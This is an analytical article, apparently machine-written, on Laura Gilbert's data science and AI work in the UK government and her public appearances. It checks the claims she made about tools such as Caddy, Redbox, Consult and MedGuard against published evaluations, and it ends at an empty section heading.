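# Laura Gilbert's talks, interviews and media appearances on AI in government

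## Gilbert's work in Downing Street and the record of public appearances

Laura Gilbert, a data scientist and former particle physicist, built two technical teams at the centre of the UK government. From September 2020 she directed 10DS, the data science team at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office. In late 2023 she also set up the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), whose engineers build AI tools for public services. She left government in January 2025 and now leads AI work at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which advises political leaders around the world. Since 2023 she has discussed this work in keynotes, podcasts and interviews, and in evidence to a committee of MPs.

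### From physics to No 10

Gilbert studied natural sciences at Cambridge and earned an Oxford doctorate in particle physics and grid computing, which spreads large calculations across many linked machines. She stayed on as a lecturer and postdoctoral researcher, according to *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a profile from the London School of Economics, where she is a visiting professor. In *Laura Gilbert’s Journey From Physics to Policy in the Age of AI*, she told Cleverly that she gave up physics after the government cut about £80 million of research funding in 2009. She turned down an opportunity in Chicago and asked the careers service for jobs that required a particle physics degree. That led to about three years in quantitative finance, the use of mathematical models in trading and investment. She also worked briefly in defence intelligence.

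Gilbert then spent nearly ten years at Rescon, a medical technology company, where she was chief technology officer. UKRI, the UK's public research funding body, lists wearable devices, systems architecture and data security among her work there in *Dr Laura Gilbert*. Accounts of how the company began differ slightly. According to the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert*, she created Rescon with a business partner. According to the interview with Cleverly, a friend from graduate school had already started the company and could not pay engineers, so Gilbert helped out alongside a day job and taught herself app development and cybersecurity.

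After the sale of Rescon, Gilbert came across an online advertisement for a director of data science at Downing Street and applied without expecting to get the job. On her first day, her new line manager advised her that she had six months to have an impact.

### What 10DS built

Gilbert explained the team's work on 27 April 2023 in a keynote at DIGIT Leader, a technology summit in Edinburgh. Carter reported in *Driving Data-led Decision-making in Government* that 10DS then had 23 people, who spent about 80% of their time building tools. When someone in No 10 asked a question, the team found data, built a model and put the result into a dashboard, an interactive page of charts and maps. Gilbert said it took between 24 hours and seven days to have a live dashboard ready for a ministerial meeting. The team would speak up if the evidence clearly did not support a decision, but it did not tell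 ministers what to decide.

One dashboard covered HS2, the high-speed railway running north from London. It showed the line on a map and let users see how different decisions would affect costs, journey times and the date when the public would start to benefit. Value for money was the hard part, because it depended on estimates of the railway's effects on businesses along the route, house prices and access to healthcare, as well as on construction costs. Gilbert acknowledged this, presenting the dashboard as the team's "best stab", good enough to show which options looked better than others and how much faster journeys would become.

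The Net Zero Map did a similar job for climate policy, where the UK has targets to meet by 2050 and several possible routes to them. A user picked the policies to fund and saw an estimate of the cost. The map then showed the country's energy flows changing over time from mostly grey (fossil fuels) to mostly coloured (renewables), so that people in the room could argue about when the costs and benefits would arrive. Carter's account of the keynote has no example of a decision that either tool changed, so it is weaker evidence of the tools' effect than of what the team built.

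rAPId had a humbler purpose. Departments were not sharing data, and Gilbert thought that some of them did not know how. An API, or application programming interface, is a standard way for one piece of software to request data from another, and setting one up normally takes a programmer. With rAPId, an official could drag an ordinary spreadsheet-style file into a browser window, and colleagues in other departments could then get at the current version.

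The team spent the rest of its time changing habits. 10DS showed its dashboards to ministers from other departments, who tended to ask why their own offices had nothing like them. "If a minister wants something, it happens bloody quickly," Gilbert told the summit. The team also trained senior civil servants in the use of evidence and promoted the "pre-mortem", in which a group imagines that its project has failed completely and works backwards to find out why.

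In March 2025, Gilbert told MPs that No 10 had once relied on large numbers of Excel spreadsheets and the occasional photograph of a table, and now had about 8,000 live data feeds, in a hearing published as Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025). She did not define a feed, and the achievement would be rather different if it meant a whole dataset than if it meant a single regularly updated statistic. Four prime ministers held office during her four and a half years there, and she said in the Cleverly interview that the team supplied models for most of the major decisions a prime minister had to make in that time.

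10DS carried on after Gilbert left. AI Engineer's *Rewiring the State* (2026), an account of a talk by team member Eoin Mulgrew, reports that the team is recruiting more AI engineering expertise for No 10 and other parts of the state.

### The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence

i.AI was a political project from the start. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said in the *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good* that he had established the team under Gilbert to work with departments on the biggest opportunities to save money and improve services. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported an initial 30 vacancies, with salaries from £64,700 to £149,990. Among the team's first tasks was to find out which government systems held data in a fit state for AI to use.

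Candidates for engineering posts sat a four-hour test. They received some data, an API and a problem, built whatever app they thought would solve it, then answered questions about their code. Gilbert told MPs that this brought in people from companies such as Microsoft and IBM. She also said the team's tagline was "radical transparency", which meant publishing its code and telling the public what it was building.

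An older reference to "i.AI" may have nothing to do with Gilbert's incubator, because the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government, already had a software unit with those initials, dating from 2022. The Incubator for Automation and Innovation's *About us* describes that unit's work on prototypes and small apps for civil servants.

The team grew more slowly than planned. Dowden announced 40 more posts in February 2024, on top of the original 30, according to *Welcome to the i.AI*. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported that the team had just over 40 people by that September, a little over 60% of the intended number. Those figures fit Gilbert's later statement to MPs that the target had been 70 and that a hiring freeze began when the 2024 election was called and lasted about eight months.

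Gilbert said that i.AI originally belonged to the Cabinet Office formally but reported to No 10. After the July 2024 election, the new government transferred it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). 10DS stayed where it was, and a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2024), confirmed that data science in the prime minister's office had not changed. In January 2025, the month Gilbert left, i.AI merged with three other bodies to form an enlarged Government Digital Service within DSIT. The official page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* calls the merged organisation "the digital centre of government". MPs asked Gilbert about it two months after the merger.

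The government broke up DSIT in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, while responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop, who writes for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called this a mistake and pointed out that i.AI was by then part of the Government Digital Service. The new AI minister is therefore responsible for getting AI into public services, but works across two departments that do not include the government's main team for building it.

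### Evidence House

Gilbert started Evidence House, a 10DS programme of free coding lessons and hackathons for civil servants, in January 2023, several months before i.AI existed. It had more than 500 members by that July, according to Modern Civil Service's *Delivering government innovation with Evidence House* (2023). A hackathon is a competition in which small teams spend a few days building a working prototype. Evidence House mixed programmers with policy and product people, gave them a real government problem and tried to develop the best ideas further.

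Some of the hackathons led to further work. After one on serious fraud, five members went on secondment to the National Crime Agency to work on the most promising proposals. The Home Office took forward several projects from another on the backlog of asylum claims. In July 2023, civil servants teamed up with students at City, University of London for a three-day generative AI hackathon, and some of the students later toured Downing Street (Hoggan, *City hackathon participants invited to 10 Downing Street*). Redbox, i.AI's assistant for summarising and answering questions about official documents, also began at a hackathon. Gilbert told MPs that private office staff, the officials who work directly for ministers, had suggested it and built the first version with engineers.

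Published figures for the amount of training the programme delivered range from about 1,500 to about 17,500 hours. University of Cambridge's *Dr Laura Gilbert CBE*, written while Gilbert was still in government, gives 12,500 hours, while the Ellison Institute's later biography gives about 1,800. Conference biographies from the Vector Institute and IGPP both give about 1,500, but their wording is so similar that they amount to one source. The programme's own page, Civil Service Careers' *What is Evidence House?*, gives "17.500 hours" in the first year for more than 1,000 members, but Gilbert gave Cleverly a figure of about 17,500 for the whole period up to her departure.

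The larger figures are more plausible. Across 1,000 members, 17,500 hours is two or three days each, about the length of a bootcamp, while 1,500 hours is 90 minutes each. Gilbert also told MPs that 500 people learned to code in Python at a single conference, which would have reached 1,500 hours of learning in three hours. The low figures probably lost a digit or count hours of teaching rather than each learner's hours. It is still odd that the programme's total for one year matches Gilbert's total for two.

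### After government

Gilbert first went to the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford to run a programme on AI for government jointly with the Tony Blair Institute. According to the Vector Institute's biography, Gilbert was seconded for one day a week to the Tony Blair Institute and for another to DSIT as an expert adviser. The programme soon moved entirely to the Tony Blair Institute, where Gilbert is Senior Director of AI and, according to UKRI, leads its AI Innovation Lab.

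These jobs affect how to read what she has said since. In Digitally Curious' *From Particle Physics to Parliament*, a 2025 podcast, Gilbert said the Tony Blair Institute was building its own technology incubator to deliver products designed for governments. Her position there gives her a professional interest in governments adopting AI. At the time of the parliamentary hearing, she was also still advising the department whose digital plans the MPs were examining, but she still criticised those plans. Asked how i.AI had gone, she said she was very pleased, "but I would be because I built it", and told the committee to ask other people.

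### The appearances and how far to trust the records

Gilbert reuses material, such as a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that experts predict events poorly. The study comes up in the podcast, in the short talk summarised in Public Digital's *Data Bites #55*, and in the conference session that Pignataro (2026) wrote up in *Predicting the Future?*. Two LSE events have recordings: *Changing the status quo*, a talk from Gilbert's time in No 10, and *Big data for public good* (2025), a panel discussion.

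| Date | Occasion | Kind of record | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2023 | DIGIT Leader, Edinburgh | Journalist's write-up by Carter | 10DS and its tools |
| Undated, while at No 10 | LSE public event | Audio from LSE | Data and reform in government |
| 25 March 2025 | House of Commons committee | Official transcript | The digital centre of government |
| May 2025 | Data Bites 55 | Organiser's write-up by Public Digital | Expert prediction, i.AI |
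| 21 June 2025 | LSE Festival, London | Audio and video from LSE | Public use of government data |
| 2025 | Digitally Curious podcast | Audio and automatic transcript | Prediction, AI in government |
| 2025 | DigiGov Expo, day two | Organiser's write-up by Pignataro | Prediction and policy |
| Undated, after leaving government | Women in Data interview | Edited questions and answers by Cleverly | Career, Evidence House |

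The committee transcript is the best of these sources for establishing what Gilbert said. It is a full official record, including the questions, and shows where she qualified a claim or disagreed with the other witness, the digital government consultant Richard Pope. However, it cannot show that her claims are true. For example, the figure of 8,000 data feeds is in the transcript because Gilbert mentioned it to MPs, and nobody at the hearing asked how she had counted them.

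The podcast transcript is useful because it is long and Gilbert speaks candidly, but software produced it and it contains obvious errors. ChatGPT appears at one point as "Jack GBD", some sentences occur twice, and the end of a question from the host, Andrew Grill, is printed as part of Gilbert's answer. The general argument is still clear, but exact phrases and unfamiliar numbers need checking against the audio.

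Cleverly's interview reads more smoothly but is probably less close to Gilbert's words. In it, Gilbert, a former quantitative analyst, recalls working in "quantum finance", presumably a mistake for quantitative finance. She also describes i.AI as an attempt to build "an API project", where she almost certainly said "AI". The interview is a reasonable source for the order of events and for what she is proud of, but a poor one for technical detail.

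Write-ups contain only what the writer chose to keep. Carter quotes Gilbert at length, but was a staff writer at DIGIT, the outlet that shares its name with the summit, and plainly admired the talk. Public Digital condensed eight minutes into a short paragraph. Pignataro's piece appeared on an events company's blog in April 2026, the year after the session it describes. Writers in this position have little reason to include an awkward question from the audience, so its absence from their accounts is very weak evidence that nobody asked one.

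## The results Gilbert reported for i.AI's tools, and how they check out

By Gilbert's count in Global Government Forum's *Scaling AI* (2024), i.AI had three products going into wider use and nine in earlier stages of testing when she left government. In public she talked mostly about six tools, usually with one striking number for each. She had told MPs to ask other people how i.AI had gone, but most of the published evaluations come from i.AI itself. According to *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the team measures time saved, accuracy and user satisfaction for every tool, and aims to run randomised trials once real users are testing it. The same article reports that people in control groups, who were meant to work without a tool, borrowed colleagues' laptops to use it. These evaluations are better evidence than a founder's recollection, but they are not independent.

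### Caddy

Caddy helps advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice on debt, benefits, housing and other problems. An adviser types a client's question into the office's usual chat program. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and a large language model, an AI system trained on text, drafts an answer with links. A supervisor edits, approves or rejects the draft, and the adviser explains the approved answer to the client. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes these steps, based on a talk by Stuart Pearson of the Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford.

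Pearson's group built and deployed the first prototype in about four weeks. The sturdier version took another year, with people spending roughly two days a week on it and help from the Cabinet Office, according to *Building Caddy* (2025), from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. Gilbert told MPs that i.AI built Caddy "with Citizens Advice", which is fair. But she gave the charity too little credit in a 2025 interview with Rutkowska, a researcher at the online public servants' network Apolitical, when she called Caddy a tool "we developed for Citizens Advice".

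Gilbert described Caddy's main result in three ways. Quinn (2024) reported in *AI for the Public Good* that Gilbert, in her keynote at the DIGIT Expo technology conference, cited a 60% improvement in the number of calls with positive outcomes for the public. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "case resolutions" had gone up by about 60%. In the Apolitical interview, she said members of the public were reporting a 60% higher resolution rate. She also said in the keynote and to Rutkowska that advisers were two and a half times more confident.

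The figures seem to come from a randomised trial that compared advisers with and without Caddy. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. The results covered more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool. On this account, the advisers judged whether they had resolved the problem, so Gilbert's statement that the public reported it looks like a mistake.

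The 60% is a relative gain. If advisers without Caddy resolved 40 cases in 100, a 60% gain would take them to 64, not to 100. The figure may be the published "one and a half times" before rounding, since 1.6 times as many is a 60% gain. Neither UKAuthority nor i.AI's own summary, *Caddy*, gives the starting rate or the number of advisers in each group. Without those, readers can't work out how many extra clients got help or how much of the difference could be due to chance. The confidence figure compares how many advisers felt confident, not how confident each of them felt.

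Random assignment makes this the strongest design behind any of Gilbert's numbers, but the outcome depends on advisers' own judgment. They knew whether they had the new tool, and an adviser can sincerely believe a problem is solved, only for the client's benefit claim to fail a month later. If the control group borrowed access, that would instead make Caddy look less useful than it was.

Supervisors passed 80% of Caddy's drafts without changes, and answers took about four minutes instead of ten. Pearson traced many of the weaker answers to vague questions and the small range of sources. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no supervisor. Either change would remove a check that was in place during the trial.

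By July 2026 Caddy was live in more than 40 local offices, with over 70 more on a waiting list and a goal of reaching all 250 in England and Wales, according to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*. Citizens Advice had planned a faster rollout. Pearson said in March 2025 that Caddy would be rolled out nationally that year, but also that the project had never had direct funding. In its 2026 description of the trial, i.AI reports the halved response time and doubled confidence but not the gain in resolved cases.

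### Redbox

Redbox was for officials in ministers' private offices, who may have to read a 200-page document, extract the main points and advise a minister who has little background in the subject. Gilbert told Rutkowska that the first version "didn't meet user needs at all". A few private offices tried it and liked the idea but not the product. The team admitted that it had misunderstood what the offices needed, and spent about six months rebuilding large parts of it.

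According to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, the early tool found the relevant passages in a document, sent them to a language model and returned an answer with references. NHS England staff worked on the references. By early 2025 Redbox was closer to a secure version of ChatGPT. Officials could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and use them with or without documents. i.AI added as little as possible to the models, because detailed built-in instructions had helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers to others (DSIT's *Redbox*, an official transparency record).

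Gilbert's evidence that the rebuild had worked was a net promoter score of about 57, which she compared with 61 for Apple and 38 for Microsoft. The score comes from one survey question, which asks people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it can range from −100 to 100. A score of 57 could mean that 67% answered 9 or 10 and 10% answered 6 or below.

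This is decent evidence that the people who answered liked Redbox, but little evidence about officials in general, because people who tried the tool once and gave up are less likely to answer a survey about it. Gilbert said that Redbox spread by word of mouth, which would also fill the sample with people already inclined to like it. The comparison with Apple is even weaker. Apple's customers can buy another phone, but the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, so many officials were comparing Redbox with having no such tool. The score also doesn't measure whether Redbox saved time or improved the advice ministers received.

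In one small outside test in July 2024, researchers for Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* asked Redbox to summarise ten transcripts. They judged the summaries generally high in quality, "though with some poorer answers", and used them alongside their own analysis.

Gilbert called Redbox "thriving" in the Apolitical interview. On 23 October 2025 i.AI announced, in a post listed in *Insights*, that it was closing the tool, and *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) confirms that the team retired the code that December. i.AI closed Redbox because technology companies had begun to offer secure assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot, inside software that departments already used, often under existing contracts, according to the government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. i.AI's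 engineers moved to other projects.

Redbox's closure does not contradict Gilbert's account of a popular tool. According to i.AI's *Building better government*, more than 6,000 people used Redbox and held 150,000 chats, or about 25 each. But the closure shows how short-lived a general-purpose government chatbot can be. The version that survived is more specialised. The Department for Business and Trade adapted Redbox for its own staff and now runs it as DBT Assist, with separate tools for particular jobs. One checks the clarity and evidence of submissions to ministers, which is quite close to the problem private offices brought to the original hackathon.

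### Consult

Consult sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. A language model proposes a list of themes, officials review it, and the software then assigns each reply to one or more themes. Officials can check and change the results.

On the Digitally Curious podcast, Gilbert said that government runs 700 or 800 consultations a year and that each traditionally took a team of "maybe 25 analysts" three or six months. She said i.AI's tool could write the report in an hour, with references back to the original comments. Taken literally, her figures mean that each consultation took 6.25 to 12.5 years of analyst time, and that government needed roughly 4,400 to 10,000 full-time analysts to handle them all.

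The government's own estimate is far lower. i.AI estimates that all manual analysis of consultations in central government takes about 75,000 working days and £20 million a year. The table compares the two estimates, assuming 220 working days in a year and a daily cost of about £267 for both.

| Basis | Work per consultation | Cost per consultation | Total work per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
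| Gilbert, low end (700 consultations, three months) | 1,375 days | about £370,000 | 4,375 analyst-years | about £260 million |
| Gilbert, high end (800 consultations, six months) | 2,750 days | about £730,000 | 10,000 analyst-years | about £590 million |
| Government estimate (spread over 750 consultations) | 100 days | about £27,000 | 340 analyst-years | £20 million |

Gilbert's description therefore implies 13 to 29 times as much work as the official estimate. The most likely explanation is that 25 analysts is what a very large consultation needs. Most consultations must be much smaller, and she probably didn't mean anyone to multiply that figure by the total number of consultations.

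The savings reported so far fit the official estimate better than Gilbert's. By July 2026 i.AI had tested Consult on 26 live consultations and saved a little over £500,000, or about £20,000 each. That would be roughly three-quarters of the average cost of a consultation on the government's figures, but only 3% to 5% on Gilbert's. However, i.AI may have calculated the savings from the same assumptions about how long manual work takes as the official estimate, so they don't independently confirm it. The government has since counted 38 consultations and savings of "millions of pounds", which would raise the average to at least £50,000. It plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027. Even if the tool replaced all manual analysis, it could not save more than £20 million a year.

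The biggest published test of Consult's accuracy used a review of the water industry that received more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking. The government announced that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to find a match. A fairer measure, from i.AI's summary of the evaluation, is that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

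Even that may be a little generous, since the reviewers started from Consult's suggestions and accepting a suggestion is easier than replacing it. The government also published F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a reviewer or a tool adds wrong themes or misses right ones. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, who scored 0.74 against each other, so it seems to sort replies about as consistently as people do.

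Gilbert's figure of an hour to write a report leaves out most of the human work. When DSIT used the software on 800 replies about digital inclusion, officials found the themes faster but still had to read every reply to write the full report. In a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, 125 reviewers checked more than 85,000 responses and kept the suggested themes for 73% of them. At 19 seconds per response, the checking took about 450 hours, still far less than the 2,000 or so that manual analysis would have taken at the rate behind the government's estimate.

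Gilbert also doubts whether the work is worth doing. On the podcast, she called Consult "a great example of answering the wrong problem with AI" and complained that people often use AI to speed up a process they should abandon. She argued that consultations are full of lobby groups and people with time to spare, so they are a poor guide to what the public thinks. She still considered Consult good work that saves money for as long as government runs consultations this way.

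She is right that people who choose to reply are not a representative sample, and faster sorting cannot fix that. But an unrepresentative consultation can still be useful. An engineer at a water company might spot a flaw in a proposal that a random sample of the public would miss, and that one reply could matter more than a thousand on a popular theme. The water review's staff read stakeholders' responses in detail as well as using Consult. Gilbert's criticism is strongest where officials treat the number of replies on each theme as a measure of public support, which a tool that counts replies by theme could encourage.

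### MedGuard and the 22,000 deaths

MedGuard began as a tool for GPs. Gilbert told Rutkowska that GPs' software warns them about two directly conflicting drugs prescribed together, but not about dangerous interactions when they add a drug to a patient's already long list. GPs already had too many pop-up warnings and told the team "Please go away." i.AI turned instead to pharmacists, who already carry out structured reviews of patients' medicines. The new plan was to identify the patients at highest risk and suggest safer prescriptions.

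Gilbert justified the project by saying that up to 22,000 people a year die in the UK because of harmful interactions between prescriptions. She applied that figure too narrowly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), the study that came out of MedGuard, gives a range of 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year for all medication errors. Those errors include any failure in treatment with medicines that could harm a patient, such as a wrong dose, and interactions account for only some of them.

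The top of the range is also 13 times the bottom. Gilbert said "up to", but an audience that hears only the top figure will imagine a problem of that size. The bottom figure matches an estimate by Elliott and colleagues of up to 1,708 deaths a year in England from avoidable harm, cited in *An Investigation of Human Errors in Medication Adverse Event Improvement Priority*. Gilbert's estimate of £1 billion in costs falls within Normand and colleagues' range of £98.5 million to £1.6 billion, but that range, too, covers all medication errors.

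Normand and colleagues tested a language model on the records of 277 patients from Cheshire and Merseyside. An experienced clinician checked each problem the model raised, looked for problems it had missed and judged the action it proposed. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but also 17% of the patients who had none. It both identified all the problems and proposed the right action for only 46.9% of patients. Most mistakes came from poor judgement about the patient's circumstances, such as applying a standard guideline to someone it did not suit. These outnumbered factual errors six to one.

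The researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases, so the 46.9% is not a success rate for ordinary patients. A third of their original sample had a recognised warning sign for unsafe prescribing, compared with about 4% of the patients they drew it from. The model also had no drug reference and saw only coded records, without doctors' written notes. A newer model with fuller records might do better, although the other models the researchers tried failed in similar ways.

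MedGuard, the pharmacists' tool, was in testing when Gilbert spoke to Rutkowska. i.AI later concluded that limitations in the data made the tool unworkable and turned the project into research, publishing 45 detailed examples of what went wrong. Gilbert used MedGuard to illustrate the importance of finding the right users, and pharmacists may well have been the right ones, but the tool never became good enough to give them.

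### Asylum rooms and grid connections

There is less to check for the remaining two tools. At DIGIT Expo, Gilbert described an algorithm that matched asylum seekers to available accommodation so that families could leave hotels sooner. She said it raised the use of rooms from about 73% to "well over 99%". If that happened in practice, the same rooms would house about a third more people. Quinn's report does not make clear whether the figure came from actual use or from a test on past data. This matters because Gilbert told MPs that one finished i.AI system, which she did not name, was never used.

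Connect helps decide which projects to link to the National Grid, and in what order. Quinn reported a possible saving of around £74 billion over ten years. The following year, Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent*, which drew on an interview with Gilbert, put it at up to £10 billion over the same length of time. At least one of these figures must be wrong. A lost decimal point could explain the difference, since £7.4 billion would fit "up to £10 billion", but that is a guess. The smaller figure is safer to repeat, but it is still a forecast, and neither article explains how the saving was calculated.

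## Why government uses evidence and technology badly, in Gilbert's account

Gilbert thinks people who make policy are too sure of their own predictions to look for evidence against them. She also thinks the civil service hires too few technical people and keeps paying for projects that don't work. She bases the first claim mostly on psychological research and the second on what she saw in Downing Street.

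### Tetlock's experts

When Gilbert joined No 10, officials used evidence less than she thought they should. Policy experts dismissed her data models, according to Pignataro, and she concluded that they often relied on personal confidence instead. Her favourite evidence for this is Philip Tetlock's study of expert prediction.

Gilbert gave her fullest account of Tetlock's study on the Digitally Curious podcast. Tetlock put 100 questions to about 284 people who worked in policy, government or journalism. In each, he asked whether something happening in the world would increase, decrease or stay about the same over the next 20 years. When the 20 years were up, the experts had done slightly better than guesswork, but worse than a model that essentially extended past figures in a straight line. They had been very confident, and when they saw the results, many argued that they had nearly been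 right.

Most of this is accurate, but the 20-year wait is not. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the project as a whole ran for almost 20 years. The forecasts were mostly for one, three or five years ahead, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. Gilbert seems to have confused the length of the project with the range of the forecasts. Her mistake makes the experts look better than they were, because a wrong forecast is more forgivable when it looks 20 years ahead instead of three.

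Her figure of 100 questions is about right. The experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. That probably explains why published counts of the predictions differ so much. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives about 28,000, while a review of *Superforecasting*, their later book, gives 82,361. If the larger figure counts three ratings per question, each expert answered about 97 questions.

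The same review has the clearest numbers on overconfidence. About 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

Gilbert also said that the experts did slightly worse in their own fields than in other people's, but not by a statistically significant amount. Pignataro's write-up of her session at DigiGov Expo 2025 leaves out that qualification. Tetlock and colleagues say only that experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, and complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

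The value of the comparison with guesswork is also disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, which helps a random guesser, who could not lose points by predicting, say, that GDP would grow by a million per cent. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, thinks experts should have to beat simple extrapolation rather than chance, and on that test they still did poorly. That test is also more useful for Gilbert, whose team was offering ministers models to add to officials' judgement.

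### Forecasters who do better

Tetlock also divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who drew on many sources and often changed direction mid-argument. The hedgehogs did worse than chance, while the foxes beat chance and sometimes beat simple extrapolation, though not by much. Formal statistical models beat everyone, which supports Gilbert's case for data science better than the result she usually quotes.

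In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, launched a four-year forecasting tournament for five teams, as The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) recounts. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team. Some of its volunteers, the "superforecasters", did reliably well. A tutorial that took about an hour to read also improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year, according to a passage from *Superforecasting* reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*.

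So Gilbert goes too far when she says that people are "pretty universally" bad at predicting the results of their decisions. Overconfidence is common, but some people predict much better than others and can improve. A government that accepted this would ask officials to put probabilities on their predictions, keep a record of those predictions, and train officials to make better ones. Gilbert already works much like a fox, in that she considers several possible outcomes and then monitors which one is happening.

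The tournament doesn't show how well anyone predicts the effects of a ten-year reform. Its questions mostly concerned events less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock also ran a few exercises that looked up to 25 years ahead. In those, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the participants had little time to think, so the results only hint that expertise can help over the long periods in Gilbert's version of the study.

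Predicting an election is also different from predicting what a policy will do. Officials know more about their own policy than about a foreign election, but they have more reason to want it to succeed. Tetlock's results are a good reason to check officials' predictions, but they don't show how often policies fail.

### The Kurzweil tally

At DigiGov Expo, Gilbert extended the argument to technology, saying that 80% of predictions about technology trends prove wrong and that 74% of fund managers report above-average performance. Pignataro calls the second figure a statistical impossibility, which is true only if "average" means the median. If three funds gain 10% and a fourth loses 50%, three of the four beat the mean. Overconfidence is still the likelier explanation for most of the 74%.

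Gilbert's other example was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who claims that 86% of his technology predictions have come true. In the session, this figure was contrasted with an assessment by members of the online forum LessWrong. According to Pignataro, they judged 12 predictions true, 15 weakly true, 10 weakly false and none false, and could not decide on 52.

These numbers do not support the point of the example. Leaving out the undecided predictions, assessors rated 27 of 37, or 73%, at least weakly true. That is below Kurzweil's claim but far above the 20% that Gilbert gives for technology experts in general. It is also odd that they rated ten predictions weakly false and none plainly false. Most likely, the labels were mixed up between the original assessment and the write-up, and 52 is the figure for "false". The tally in this account is therefore not reliable enough to quote.

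### Pre-mortems, mixed teams and framing

Gilbert's remedies are meant to make a group doubt itself before it decides. She told the DIGIT Leader summit in 2023 that people who have to make a big decision quickly are heavily influenced by that day's newspapers and by what senior ministers or the Treasury want. Pre-mortems, which start by assuming that the project has failed, make it less risky to speak up, because officials can suggest causes of failure as part of the exercise rather than as criticism of the minister's plan. Carter reports that 10DS hoped this would help ministers to notice the pressures on them.

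At DigiGov she also recommended deliberately mixed teams, getting people to work with numbers, and watching for anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have already heard. One way to guard against anchoring would be to ask each official to write down a cost before anyone mentions the minister's figure. Neither write-up gives an example of a decision that these methods changed, and the forecasting tutorial is better supported by evidence.

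### Policy made overnight

*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), an article in Heywood Quarterly, is blunter about Downing Street than Gilbert's earlier talks. She writes that she more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" make a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. She doesn't name the policies, but she complains that nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, and least of all asked the people who would have to carry them out.

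Her main example, Transforming Rehabilitation, predates her time in government. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, and gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies without running a pilot. The contracts, part of a £3.7 billion reform, paid the companies partly by results. Gilbert says this could not work because reoffending figures take two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company.

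It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. By Gilbert's account, the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each. If the share had fallen by a twentieth, for example, the total number of offences would still have risen by about 16%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. These figures show that the reform missed its goal, but not how much of the rise in offences it caused. Gilbert also says the ministry overrode a parliamentary committee's objections, but she dates the committee's warning to 2016, two years after the launch.

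Her second, much smaller example is from April 2022, when the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". The month before, Gilbert had attended the opening of a new prison, where staff explained that the word was part of their approach to rehabilitation. She points to decades of research on how labels affect offenders, but admits that she can find no study showing that "resident" reduces reoffending. So this is an example of a decision made without looking at the evidence, not one shown to have done harm.

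Gilbert writes that anybody working in the field could have explained why the probation reform would fail, yet she usually cites Tetlock to show that experts predict poorly even in their own fields. Both claims can be true. Probation staff only had to know how the system worked to see that the contracts relied on data that would arrive too late; they did not need to forecast the reoffending rate in 2018. Government can distrust experts' predictions and still ask them about problems they can already see.

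### What AI could add

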